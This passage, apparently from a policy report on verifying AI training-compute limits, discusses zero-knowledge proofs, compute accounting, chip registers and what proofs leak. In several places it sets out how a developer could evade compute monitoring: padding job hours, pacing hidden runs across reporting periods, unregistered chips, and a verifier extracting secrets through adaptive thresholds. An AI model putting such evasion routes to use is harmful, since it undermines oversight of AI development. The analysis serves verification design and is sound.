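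**Extra computation for each answer** lets a finished model try many solutions or reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about 100 times as much training. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

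Erben and colleagues disagree. They leave out the computation a model uses to produce answers, unless it is part of training, because it happens after the developer has finished the model. Only their rule is workable for a proof, because anyone who holds the weights can later decide to use more computation on each answer, and no record of the training can show how much they will use.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. The estimates are good evidence that developers can get around a fixed limit, but they are too rough to use in a formula for deciding whether a proof is valid.

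### What a proof can check

A developer can prove that it followed a given rule when it turned one set of sealed weights into another. For example, it can prove that a run continued from an earlier model or started from random weights. For a merger, the developer proves that each new weight is the stated average of the old ones, which takes far less computation than proving a training step. For an expansion, it can similarly prove that it copied the small model's weights into the right places. For answers that the model generated for its own training, the developer can use the sealed seeds described earlier, although the proof would take a lot of computation.

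The origin of training data is harder to prove, because a seal on a dataset fixes the text but doesn't show who wrote it. A developer could train on a secret teacher model's answers and declare them as human writing. Developers could prove that an example belongs to a well-known public dataset, but much of the data they use is private.

Other rules require someone to judge whether an abandoned experiment contributed only lessons, whether one company acted on another's behalf, and whether a small modification created a new danger. The developer can prove that a list of minor items adds up to less than 20% of the total, but not that the list is complete.

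The statement should therefore claim only what the weights can support, such as "These weights descend only from the listed runs, which together used at most 10^24 FLOP." The developer can describe its data and experiments in separate declarations, which inspectors can check by other means.

### A worked family tree

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer makes two copies of the model, trains one further on mathematics and the other on code, then averages their weights and trains the result a little more.

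| Model | Own training | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Mathematics version | 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| Coding version | 2.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Merged model | 0.3 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^23 |

The merged model's total contains each of the four runs once:

**6.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.3 = 9.8.**

Adding the totals of the two versions would count the base model twice and give 15.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the limit. Counting only the larger version would give 8.3 × 10^23, and a per-run proof would show 0.3 × 10^23.

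The verifier can do this sum without opening the seals. It knows that the two versions share a base model because both started from weights with the same hash. It multiplies the sealed lineage totals of the two versions, divides by the seal of the base model so that the base is counted only once, and multiplies by the seal of the final run. For longer histories, it is easier to give each model a list of all the runs that contributed to it. A merger then combines the lists and keeps one copy of each run.

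The developer can train the merged model for another 2 × 10^22 FLOP before it reaches the limit, and the mathematics version for another 2.5 × 10^23. The choice of rules can still change the result. If the developer spent 5 × 10^22 FLOP generating private data for the mathematics version, the Commission's rule would raise the merged model's total to 1.03 × 10^24, which is over the limit.

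## How could a developer prove that no larger run took place?

Proving that no run used more than 10^24 FLOP requires very different evidence from proving that one declared run stayed within that limit. A proof about the declared run stays valid even if the developer secretly does a larger one. To support the claim about all runs, the developer has to explain what every chip did in every hour, because a larger run could have used any hours left unexplained.

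A rival state that fears a secret model needs the claim to cover all of the developer's runs. MIRI argues in a working draft that a figure such as a model's total training FLOP isn't enough to rule out covert development. Verifiers would also need evidence of every workload and safeguards against hidden ones.

Small developers can skip this if all their chips together are too slow to reach the limit, but a company with 100,000 chips has to show where its capacity went. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

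### Compute accounting

The method for this is compute accounting. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe it as measuring how much computing a party did and checking that declared uses account for nearly all of it. In outline:

1. The developer lists its chips and seals a record of every job, including which chips it used and for how long.
2. The verifier checks a random sample of jobs, to confirm that they took place as described and that none was part of a forbidden run.
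3. The verifier adds up the chip-hours of the declared jobs and the hours when chips were provably idle or switched off.
4. It subtracts this sum from all the hours that the listed chips had available. The remainder has to be too small for a forbidden run.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, which gives it 744,000 chip-hours in March. It used 500,000 on a declared training run and 200,000 on answering customers, and another 39,000 were idle. That leaves 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.7% of the total, unaccounted for. The verifier can do this subtraction on sealed numbers by dividing the seal on the total by the seals on the jobs and the idle time. The developer then proves that the sealed remainder is at most, say, 1% of the total.

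The record must not count any hour twice. The verifier also has to look for duplicate jobs, since a developer could run a computation once, declare it as two jobs and use the spare hours for something else.

Petrie and colleagues would base the accounts on receipts from their security processors, which can also confirm that a chip was idle. The developer combines the receipts to show that none of the work went into a run above the limit and that the total matches the data centre's capacity. A company that runs scientific simulations could similarly show that its chips did no AI work in a given month.

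Real workloads never add up to a data centre's peak capacity in FLOP, so the accounts are easier to balance in chip-hours. Petrie and colleagues leave open the problem of work brought in from outside, for example when a file of supposed training data contains the results of earlier computation.

The processors also need a way to determine what a job was. Petrie and Aarne discuss options that include keeping detailed logs for people to audit, having developers declare their computations for the hardware to check, and letting developers use the chips only through a restricted set of software commands. The last option makes checking simpler but gives developers less freedom.

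Cloud companies could start with a rougher version. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a provider calculate each customer's compute as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips, then compare the total with the hours it billed. This would expose a customer missing from the usage records, but not a provider that trained a model for itself, because nobody would receive a bill.

### How much can stay unexplained?

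No account will balance perfectly, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance. Let R be the combined top speed of the listed chips and H the length of the period. If a share e of their capacity stays unexplained, the largest run that fits inside it is

**e · R · H.**

To rule out a hidden run of size T, the unexplained share has to be below T / (R · H).

For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, R · H is 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Ruling out a hidden run of 10^25 therefore means explaining about 98.7% of capacity, and ruling out one of 10^24 means explaining about 99.9%. A longer period makes the requirement stricter:

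| Period | Peak capacity of 100,000 H100s | Share to explain for 10^25 | Share to explain for 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 96.1% | 99.61% |
| 90 days | 7.7 × 10^26 | 98.7% | 99.87% |
| 1 year | 3.1 × 10^27 | 99.68% | 99.968% |
| 2 years | 6.2 × 10^27 | 99.84% | 99.984% |

Pacing is a problem here too. A developer could deliver a valid account every 90 days, leave 1.3% unexplained each time, and put all the unexplained compute into one slow run. After eight periods, the run would have used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. H therefore has to be the longest time an evader might keep a run going, not the time between reports.

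The parties could instead keep a running total of unexplained compute that never resets. This is more practical than a lifetime limit on all usage because serving customers doesn't add to the total, but innocent gaps in the records still would. If a developer with 100,000 H100s can't explain 0.5% of its capacity, the total grows by 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP every 90 days and passes 10^25 in the third period. The verifier would need a way to investigate such gaps and remove them from the total.

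A developer with more chips also has to account for a larger share of their capacity. With a million H100s, it would have to account for 99.87% of capacity over 90 days to rule out a run of 10^25 operations. The figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, the share it could leave unexplained is half as large.

Even these tolerances are too generous if a developer can combine declared and hidden work. It could declare a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then secretly continue training the same model in the unexplained hours. If D is the lineage total of the largest declared model, the condition becomes

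**D + e · R · H ≤ T.**

If the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares a model of 6 × 10^24, it can leave only 4 × 10^24 unexplained, or about 0.5% of the capacity of the 100,000 chips over 90 days. Baker and colleagues suggest a simpler buffer, such as checking declared use and undeclared use each against half the real limit.

### Invented jobs and padded jobs

Whether a developer can meet such a tolerance depends on how it might falsify the accounts. Random checks are good at catching jobs that never took place. If 1.3% of the declared chip-hours are invented, about 350 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one invented chip-hour. If 0.13% are invented, the same chance requires about 3,500 checks. Neither number is large for a fleet with 216 million chip-hours in the period.

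Padding, where a developer declares a real job but exaggerates how long it took, is harder to catch. For example, a developer could claim 40% utilisation for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 7 million H100-hours. If the chips really reached 50%, the job took only 5.6 million, and the other 1.4 million hours are enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Repeating part of the declared run would confirm its results, but not how many hours it needed.

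Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this using sensors outside the chips.

The verifier can assume that the developer is efficient and count only the hours each job would have taken at high utilisation. This removes the benefit of padding, but it also penalises honest developers. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and an honest developer reaches 40%, the developer can explain only 80% of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help developers run their chips more efficiently.

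A verifier can estimate operations from electricity use by measuring the chips' power and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. Operations per unit of energy vary with the type of work, the number format, and the chip's temperature and age. The verifier also has to allow for calculations that training software repeats to save memory.

Each declared job should produce a certain pattern of power use and data traffic over time. The verifier counts the hours in which the measured pattern matches it.

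A tolerance of 1.3% is very demanding for any of these methods. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is about as much as the whole tolerance. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction doesn't matter much. Security features inside the chips could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect current ones to be hackable. Accounting credibly for a large fleet to within 1% will probably require better hardware.

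### Making the remainder harmless

A developer doesn't have to explain every hour of chip time if it can show that nobody could have used the unexplained hours for a large run. The most promising way is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't train a model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips.

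If the limit works, the largest hidden run depends on the speed of one group, not the whole fleet. A group of 128 H100s can perform 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at top speed, so a developer could leave every hour of every group unexplained and still rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP in that period. To rule out the same run over two years, each group could have at most 16 chips. Both results fail if developers can carry half-trained weights from one group to another, which is the weakness described in the section on groups of chips.

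The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the design by Petrie and colleagues are both compatible with this approach. Under Petrie and colleagues' design, users who prove that their chips are in small, poorly connected clusters might not have to prove what they ran.

The verifier can also classify workloads, checking whether chips were training a model without learning which one. Baker and colleagues point out that under a rule against large training runs, the verifier only has to separate training from other work and then check the training in full, and doesn't need proof that every customer's answer came from the declared model. For a company whose chips mostly serve customers, this removes most of the checking.

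Researchers have tested two kinds of signal for detecting training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, but the method was less accurate on disguised workloads and requires protection against tampering. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a facility's power meter to detect at least 96% of unconcealed training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only in simulations. These error rates are too high for classification alone to support a 1% tolerance, but the verifier can use it to choose which hours to examine.

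Work that isn't AI needs its own checks. A verifier can confirm cryptocurrency mining quickly from the results, while a physics simulation might need a special protocol. The developer could also move such work to ordinary processors, which would take it out of the accounts. Baker and colleagues add that a major AI company deserves closer scrutiny if it says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

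If other methods fail, the developer can switch chips off and let the verifier confirm that they stay off. The draft treaty requires this for chips whose use the parties can't verify. This method works only in advance, because it can't show what the chips did before they were switched off.

### Chips on no register

All of this accounting starts from a register of chips. A developer can account for every hour of use on the registered chips and still have trained a forbidden model on others. Better cryptography can't fix this, because a signature can show that a chip is genuine but can't show that the register is complete. The developer can prove only that "no run on the chips in this register exceeded T." To extend this claim to all chips, the parties need evidence from outside the proof.

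If the missing chips have a combined top speed of M, the full condition is

**D + e · R · H + M · H ≤ T.**

A developer needs only 1,300 H100s to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 130 to perform 10^24. Omitting 1,300 chips from a register of 100,000 therefore leaves the same gap as failing to account for 1.3% of capacity.

A register and its inspectors would have to establish several things:

- **Factories register every chip they make.** *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of production lines to look for unregistered chips.
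- **The register includes chips without security hardware.** Otherwise somebody could stockpile them and build a large cluster that issues no receipts.
- **Each chip stays with its registered owner.** Inspectors would visit a random sample and also check that the chips aren't part of a powerful unregistered cluster.
- **Discarded chips no longer work.** Baker and colleagues would follow chips from the factory until someone destroys them.
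- **Owners have declared the chips they bought before the register began.** This is the hardest to establish, because nobody followed those chips from the start.

Random sampling works well for detecting registered chips that have gone missing. If 1,300 of a developer's 100,000 registered chips have disappeared, an inspector who asks to see 350 at random has a 99% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But a chip that was never registered can't appear in the sample, however many chips the inspector checks.

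### Do hidden sites dominate the problem?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that successful verification depends on inspectors finding hidden capacity, because otherwise the system monitors only the compute that owners choose to show.

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. If all of those were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in under three hours. They are probably scattered among many owners, but an evader would need only a tiny fraction of them.

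Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, either. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 H100s, but in a test, one automated search of satellite images missed every data centre below that size. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

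Those results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. No improvement in the accounts of registered chips would rule out a run at such a site.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give the best reply, which is that the supply of new chips is much easier to control. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, nobody can add to a hidden stock. The parties then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

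For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Tracking also works better than searching when a developer spreads training over many sites, because each site may be too small to notice but still needs chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such training will work with little loss, so their plans cover small data centres too. They still expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort.

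For the initial search, states would have to combine several kinds of evidence. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spying can help a state learn how much another is investing in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what those chips compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including a group for covert projects. People may be the best source of evidence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a secret project would also need builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

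The reply is convincing about future chips, but existing ones remain a risk. Even if a hidden stock can't grow, better algorithms make it more useful. If the compute needed for a given model falls sixfold a year, 10,000 hidden H100s that need 12 days to train it now will need two days next year. Old chips eventually fail, but probably not fast enough to offset that. Every year without tracking also adds chips that inspectors will later have to find, so a register is worth starting well before anyone has a working proof.

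## What does each statement reveal to the verifier?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data behind a statement, but the verifier reads the statement. The verifier also sees how many proofs arrive, when they arrive, and which chips or training runs they cover. A developer can therefore reveal the size of its fleet or the date it started training a new model, even if it keeps every measurement secret.

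The cryptography can work as intended and still allow this. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only the public information could have faked a record of the exchange that looks just like the real one. The real record therefore reveals nothing about the secret data beyond what the public information already does, and the definition doesn't limit how much that is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make this kind of privacy claim for their training proofs. It covers everything except the public record of the run and whether the verifier accepted it.

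In **disclosure by content**, the verifier learns from the statement itself that the developer kept the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that a compliance test ideally output only yes or no, which is a single bit. Keeping the output this small matters because a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm, though stealing a large model's weights could take terabytes.

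**Disclosure by form** is whatever the verifier can work out from the way the developer builds and delivers the proofs. In the March example, the developer hands over 1,488,000 signed readings. Even if it hid the serial numbers, the verifier could divide by the 744 hours in March and get 2,000 chips. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

Some precautions take little effort. The developer should deliver each proof at a fixed time, whether its chips were busy or idle, because a proof that always came late after a busy month would reveal that the chips had been busy. It also needs a new random number for every seal. If it used the same one twice, the verifier could divide one seal by the other, cancel the randomness and test guesses about the difference between the two readings.

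A plain hash can't replace a seal, because it doesn't hide a secret that the verifier can guess. If the secret is a chip count below a million, the verifier can hash every possible count and look for a match. A verifier might also be able to guess network traffic, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have their tap mix a secret key into each fingerprint.

### Limits on chips

With a **per-chip rate**, the verifier has to know the limit, the measuring interval and the chips on the register, but each reading can stay hidden. If every chip has its own proof, the verifier can count the chips and see which one failed. The developer could instead give a single proof that every chip on the register kept to the limit, but a failure would not show which chip was responsible.

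A **group total** lets the developer seal the sum as well as the readings. Whoever keeps the register could also seal the list of chip serial numbers, and the developer would prove that each reading came from a different chip on the list. The register could hide the number of chips too by including empty entries that always count as zero. Padding 2,000 chips to 5,000 entries would raise the number of readings in March from about 1.5 million to 3.7 million. The verifier would learn only that the developer has at most 5,000 chips, and could no longer work out that they had averaged less than 19% of their top speed. The drawback is that the verifier has to trust whoever keeps the register.

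Detailed hardware logs can reveal what the statement is meant to hide. In the FLOP counter that Petrie and Aarne describe, each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip session that could have influenced its data. A single running total would count some work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 FLOP, sends the result to another that performs 1,000, and gets it back, a simple counter would show 5,000 instead of 3,000. The signed certificate can include the whole log, which shows how many sessions contributed and how much work each did. Even if the log is encrypted, its size reveals roughly how many sessions there were. A million entries take up about 30 megabytes, so a 3-megabyte file suggests around 100,000 sessions. The security processors should check the log and export only the final claim.

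**Fixed windows** reveal little beyond this. The window dates are public, each total stays hidden, and the verifier receives one answer per window. It can't tell whether the computation happened in the first week of a window or the last.

**Sliding windows** produce more answers, such as 365 a year instead of 12. Passes still reveal very little about timing, since each one shows only that usage stayed below the same limit, but a failure reveals the day on which the total went over. The verifier also needs each day's seals separately so that it can drop the oldest day from the total, and the number of seals each day shows when chips joined or left the group.

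A **lifetime total** reveals the least about when the developer used its chips. The developer supplies only the latest reading of each chip, which doesn't show when the chip did its work. But the chips also have to sign readings when they change hands, so the verifier sees purchases, sales and retirements. And because the total never falls, the first missing proof shows roughly when the developer reached the limit. With a prepaid allowance, a request for a top-up similarly suggests that the developer has nearly used up its allowance.

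### Limits on training runs

A **per-run total** requires the developer to publish a hash before training starts. The verifier therefore learns how many declared runs there are and when each one begins. In the June 2026 design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the list of public values also includes:

- training settings, among them the number of steps and the schedule;
- the hashes of weights and intermediate results;
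- the tap's fingerprints of network traffic;
- the size of the proofs;
- the positions the verifier sampled, once it has opened its seed;
- whether the verifier accepted.

The weights, the data and the detailed specification stay private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, but point out that developers already disclose both under the rules the design is meant to serve. That answer is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but a rival state may not have access to those disclosures. The design also publishes its hashes on a public ledger, where competitors can read them.

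The proofs' size reveals little, because the design can fold them into a file of about 200 kilobytes however large the computation. The time the developer takes to answer a challenge could reveal more. Proving one Llama 3.1 405B step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips but only 25 minutes on 16,384, so a quick reply suggests a small model or a large proving cluster. The developer can avoid revealing this by always replying at the deadline.

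Network monitoring can also reveal secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that gives the verifier only hashes of the traffic and cleans up the connection metadata. The developer must be able to confirm that the device computes and sends those hashes correctly, or the verifier could use it to smuggle out secrets. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) warns that the timing and volume of traffic can leak sensitive information even when the data is encrypted. She adds that a chip's performance counters could help a verifier check declared work, but that researchers have shown such counters can expose secrets inside protected programs.

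A **lineage total** also reveals how models are related, because the matching hashes show which versions share a base model and which ones the developer later merged. If the base is a public model on the register, the verifier learns which one. The compute totals can remain sealed. Xia and colleagues report that proofs of single training steps can be folded into one certificate for a whole run. In principle, a developer could do the same for a family of runs and show only the last certificate, though nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model.

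**Full accounting** discloses the most, because it compares all the computation the chips did with the most they could have done. A verifier that doesn't know this capacity can learn little from a tolerance of 1%. The parties could instead set the tolerance in FLOP, and a trusted register could supply the capacity for the proof without revealing it to the verifier.

Checks on individual jobs also leak information. Suppose the verifier samples 350 chip-hours at random, and training needs a different check from serving customers. The verifier can then estimate the share of chip-hours spent on training to within about five percentage points by counting the checks of each type. Sensors that measure power or network traffic would also show when the chips were busy, unless a sealed device analyses the readings and outputs only the result.

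| Statement | What the verifier has to know | What the developer can seal | What the form gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip rate | Limit, interval, register | Every reading | Number of chips, and which one failed |
| Group total | Limit, period, register or a seal on it | Total, readings, serial numbers | Number of chips, unless the list is padded |
| Fixed window | Limit, calendar | Total for each window | Which windows failed |
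| Sliding window | Limit, length, size of each step | Total for each window | Day of a failure, and days when chips joined or left |
| Lifetime total | Limit, transfers of chips | Total and readings | Purchases and sales, and when the total reached the limit |
| Per-run total | Limit, hash published at the start, number of steps | Weights, data, specification, running count | Number of runs, start dates, length and pace |
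| Lineage total | Limit, links between runs or a final certificate | Compute for each run | Family tree, and any public base model |
| Full accounting | Limit, period, tolerance, register or a seal on it | Work in each job, unexplained remainder | Mix of job types, and perhaps busy hours |

### Finding a total with seven questions

One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a verifier that can choose the threshold can narrow down the total by asking repeatedly. Suppose it knows that a sealed total lies between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. It asks the developer to prove that the total is below the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, then does the same with the half that contains the total. The table shows this process for a true total of 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

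| Question: is the total at most ... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.00 × 10^23 to 3.16 × 10^24 |
| 5.62 × 10^23 | No | 5.62 × 10^23 to 3.16 × 10^24 |
| 1.33 × 10^24 | Yes | 5.62 × 10^23 to 1.33 × 10^24 |
| 8.66 × 10^23 | Yes | 5.62 × 10^23 to 8.66 × 10^23 |
| 6.98 × 10^23 | No | 6.98 × 10^23 to 8.66 × 10^23 |
| 7.77 × 10^23 | Yes | 6.98 × 10^23 to 7.77 × 10^23 |
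| 7.37 × 10^23 | Yes | 6.98 × 10^23 to 7.37 × 10^23 |

After seven questions the top of the range is less than 6% above the bottom. In general, finding a total to within 10% takes

**log₂(ln 1000 / ln 1.1) ≈ 6.2 questions,**

which rounds up to seven. Each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, and a "no" needs no proof at all, because the developer simply can't produce one.

The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance. A verifier that chooses seven thresholds one at a time can narrow the range to one of 128 bands. If the parties instead spread seven thresholds evenly over the same range beforehand, the verifier can narrow it only to one of eight bands, each with a top about 2.4 times its bottom. The parties must also fix the chips and the periods, because a verifier that can change either can learn just as much with a single threshold.

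Baker and colleagues note that a verifier may want to keep some tests secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a compute limit, since knowing the limit doesn't help anyone forge a reading.

Rules made in good faith can cause a milder version of the same problem. A developer that answers separately for 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP reveals each model's total to within a factor of ten. Each time a government revises its threshold, a new proof about an old sealed total reveals whether that total is under another threshold. An agreement could cap the number of thresholds that apply to any one total and apply revised thresholds only to later periods or runs.

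### Subtracting one window from the next

A developer might think it harmless to publish its totals, as long as they stay below the limit. With sliding windows, though, neighbouring totals share all but two of their days. For a 30-day window that moves forward daily,

**today's total − yesterday's total = today's work − the work done 30 days ago.**

Suppose a cluster normally performs 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. From day 61 to day 70 it performs 6 × 10^22 a day, then goes back to normal. The limit is 10^24 FLOP.

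| Window ends on | Published total | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 6.0 × 10^23 | None |
| Day 61 | 6.4 × 10^23 | +4 × 10^22 |
| Day 70 | 1.00 × 10^24 | +4 × 10^22 |
| Day 71 | 1.00 × 10^24 | None |
| Day 91 | 9.6 × 10^23 | −4 × 10^22 |
| Day 100 | 6.0 × 10^23 | −4 × 10^22 |

Anyone who reads these totals can see that a job started on day 61, lasted ten days and used 4 × 10^23 FLOP more than usual. The fall from day 91 to day 100 confirms it. If the verifier also has the totals from the day the counters started, when there was no earlier work to drop out, it can reconstruct the usage on every day.

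Fixed windows would reveal less. The total for days 61 to 90 would be 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^23 for the month before, so the verifier would learn that the month was busier but not when the job ran or how long it lasted.

If the developer publishes only proofs, the verifier receives the same answer every day, because the total never exceeds the limit of 10^24. The verifier can still subtract one sealed total from another, but it can't open the sealed difference. The totals should therefore stay sealed even when they are well below the limit.

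### The running count in a training proof

The running count of FLOP in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is public, although it doesn't appear on their list of public values. The verifier can subtract the count at one step from the count at another and divide by the number of steps between them, so two sampled steps are enough. For a standard language model, the increase per step is about

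**6 × number of weights × tokens per step.**

In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion weights processes 10 million tokens per step, and each step adds 6 × 10^18 FLOP to the count. A verifier that knows the number of tokens per step can calculate the number of weights from this increase. The design keeps the number of tokens per step in the private specification, so the verifier may have to guess it. If it assumes between 4 and 16 million tokens, the model must have between 63 and 250 billion weights.

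The developer may reveal the number of tokens in another claim. Besides FLOP, the design allows limits on the total number of tokens, and it can track any such quantity with the same kind of public counter. The verifier can then divide the increase in FLOP by the increase in tokens to get six times the number of weights, without guessing the token count.

Other public values let an outsider recover two of the main dimensions in the specification, the number of layers and the width, even though the specification never leaves the developer's machines. The developer publishes six hashes per layer at each step, so 756 hashes per step imply 126 layers. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and a standard model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives a width of about 16,370, close to the actual 16,384.

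The count also reveals the size of the cluster, because the hashes arrive as training proceeds. If the count rises by 6 × 10^18 FLOP every 15 seconds, the cluster is performing 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that rate requires about 1,000 H100s. A pause in the hashes suggests a crash, and a larger increase per step suggests that the developer has increased the batch size.

A committed count would avoid most of this. The developer would seal the FLOP count for each step and prove that each figure follows from the private specification. It would then use the combined seal to prove that the total is within the limit, as it does with chip readings.

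*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers a partial precedent. Its proofs reveal only a few hashes, the budgets and whether the developer followed the policy, and they hide which examples the training used. A developer can choose to disclose coarse counts through seals that add up in the same way.

With a committed count, the verifier still sees the number of steps and the limit. If a run took 166,666 steps and stayed below 10^24 FLOP, the average step can't have used more than about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. This bound is close to the true average if the developer used nearly all of its allowance. Hiding the number of steps would be harder, because the verifier compares it with the number of exchanges the tap recorded. The tap could seal its own count and let the developer prove that the two match, but this would make the tap more complicated.

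### Failed and missing proofs

A developer that has exceeded the limit can't produce a valid proof, so the verifier will usually receive none. But a proof could also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a broken counter or the loss of the random numbers the developer needs to use its seals.

The verifier still needs strict rules for unanswered challenges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count even a late answer as non-compliance. Suppose 1% of the steps in a run are false and the verifier samples 100. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no false steps. If the developer could twice claim a technical fault and get a new sample, the chance of at least one clean sample would rise to 75%. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest either presuming that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treating the refusal itself as a violation.

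How much a failure reveals depends on how close the limit is to normal use. Suppose an honest developer's monthly total averages 8 × 10^23 FLOP with a standard deviation of 10^23, and the developer doesn't adjust its work to the limit. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance in any month that the developer is doing forbidden work, which always pushes its total over the limit.

| Limit | How often an honest developer fails | Chance that a failure means forbidden work | Room for hidden work in an average month |
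|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^23 | Six months a year | 2% | None |
| 9 × 10^23 | About two months a year | 6% | 1 × 10^23 |
| 1.0 × 10^24 | Once in about four years | 31% | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | Once in about 2,600 years | 99.7% | 4 × 10^23 |

If the limit is close to normal use, failures show the verifier which months were busy but are almost no evidence of cheating. A higher limit makes failures rare and strong evidence of cheating, but it also lets an evader use more compute without exceeding it. A careful developer would slow its chips down before reaching the limit, so most honest failures would come from faults. These could be common in training proofs, where hardware errors alone may make an honest run fail.

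A missing proof can reveal a company's plans even when exceeding the threshold is legal. A company may train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as long as it notifies the Commission. If it publishes a monthly proof that its newest model is below the threshold and then stops, competitors can guess that a larger model is coming. Sending the proofs only to the regulator would prevent this.

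A failure also tends to lead to further disclosure. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly intrusive responses. The verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate one site more closely, have the compliance tests output more information, and let more people inspect the developer's records. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off its clusters during the investigation. A verifier that wants a rival's secrets therefore has a reason to treat every fault as suspicious.

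The developer needs ways to clear itself of suspicion without revealing its records. If missing readings count as work at top speed, the developer could prove that its total would be below the limit without those assumed hours. For false alarms from software that classifies workloads, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer build a small, harmless job that sets off the same alarm, which would show that the alarm proves nothing about the real job.

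### Whose secrets should give way?

The verifier's need for a complete list of chips conflicts most directly with the developer's wish for privacy. A proof about a sealed list is useless to a rival state that can't tell whether the list is missing 100 chips, which Gloria Z calculates could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. The state would also like to know the size of the fleet for its own military planning, but it will mention only verification when it demands the number.

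Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, since a list of data centres contains no weights or algorithms. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the list to choose military targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and states can also deter attacks or shield their sites.

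Sealing the register and opening only a random sample would protect less than it appears to. If an inspector asks to see 350 of 100,000 chips, over 99% of the serial numbers stay secret, but a site with a tenth of the chips is practically certain to appear in the sample. A site with only 100 chips has a 30% chance of appearing. The sample exposes the large sites, which satellites can often find anyway, and tends to miss the small ones that worry the verifier most.

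A limit on a group of chips doesn't require developers to reveal run schedules. Competitors can use a run's start date, length and pace to estimate when to expect the next model, and these details help the verifier only if the statement is about that run. Developers have good reason to resist any wording that reveals them to a rival without making the limit harder to evade.

If a verifier needs such details, delaying their release can make them less sensitive. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to hardware logs only after a set time, so that developers worry less about leaking their latest methods. A start date matters much less to competitors once the model is on sale. But a six-month delay gives an evader six months to use a forbidden model, so delay is better suited to the supporting records than to the proof that the developer kept to the limit.

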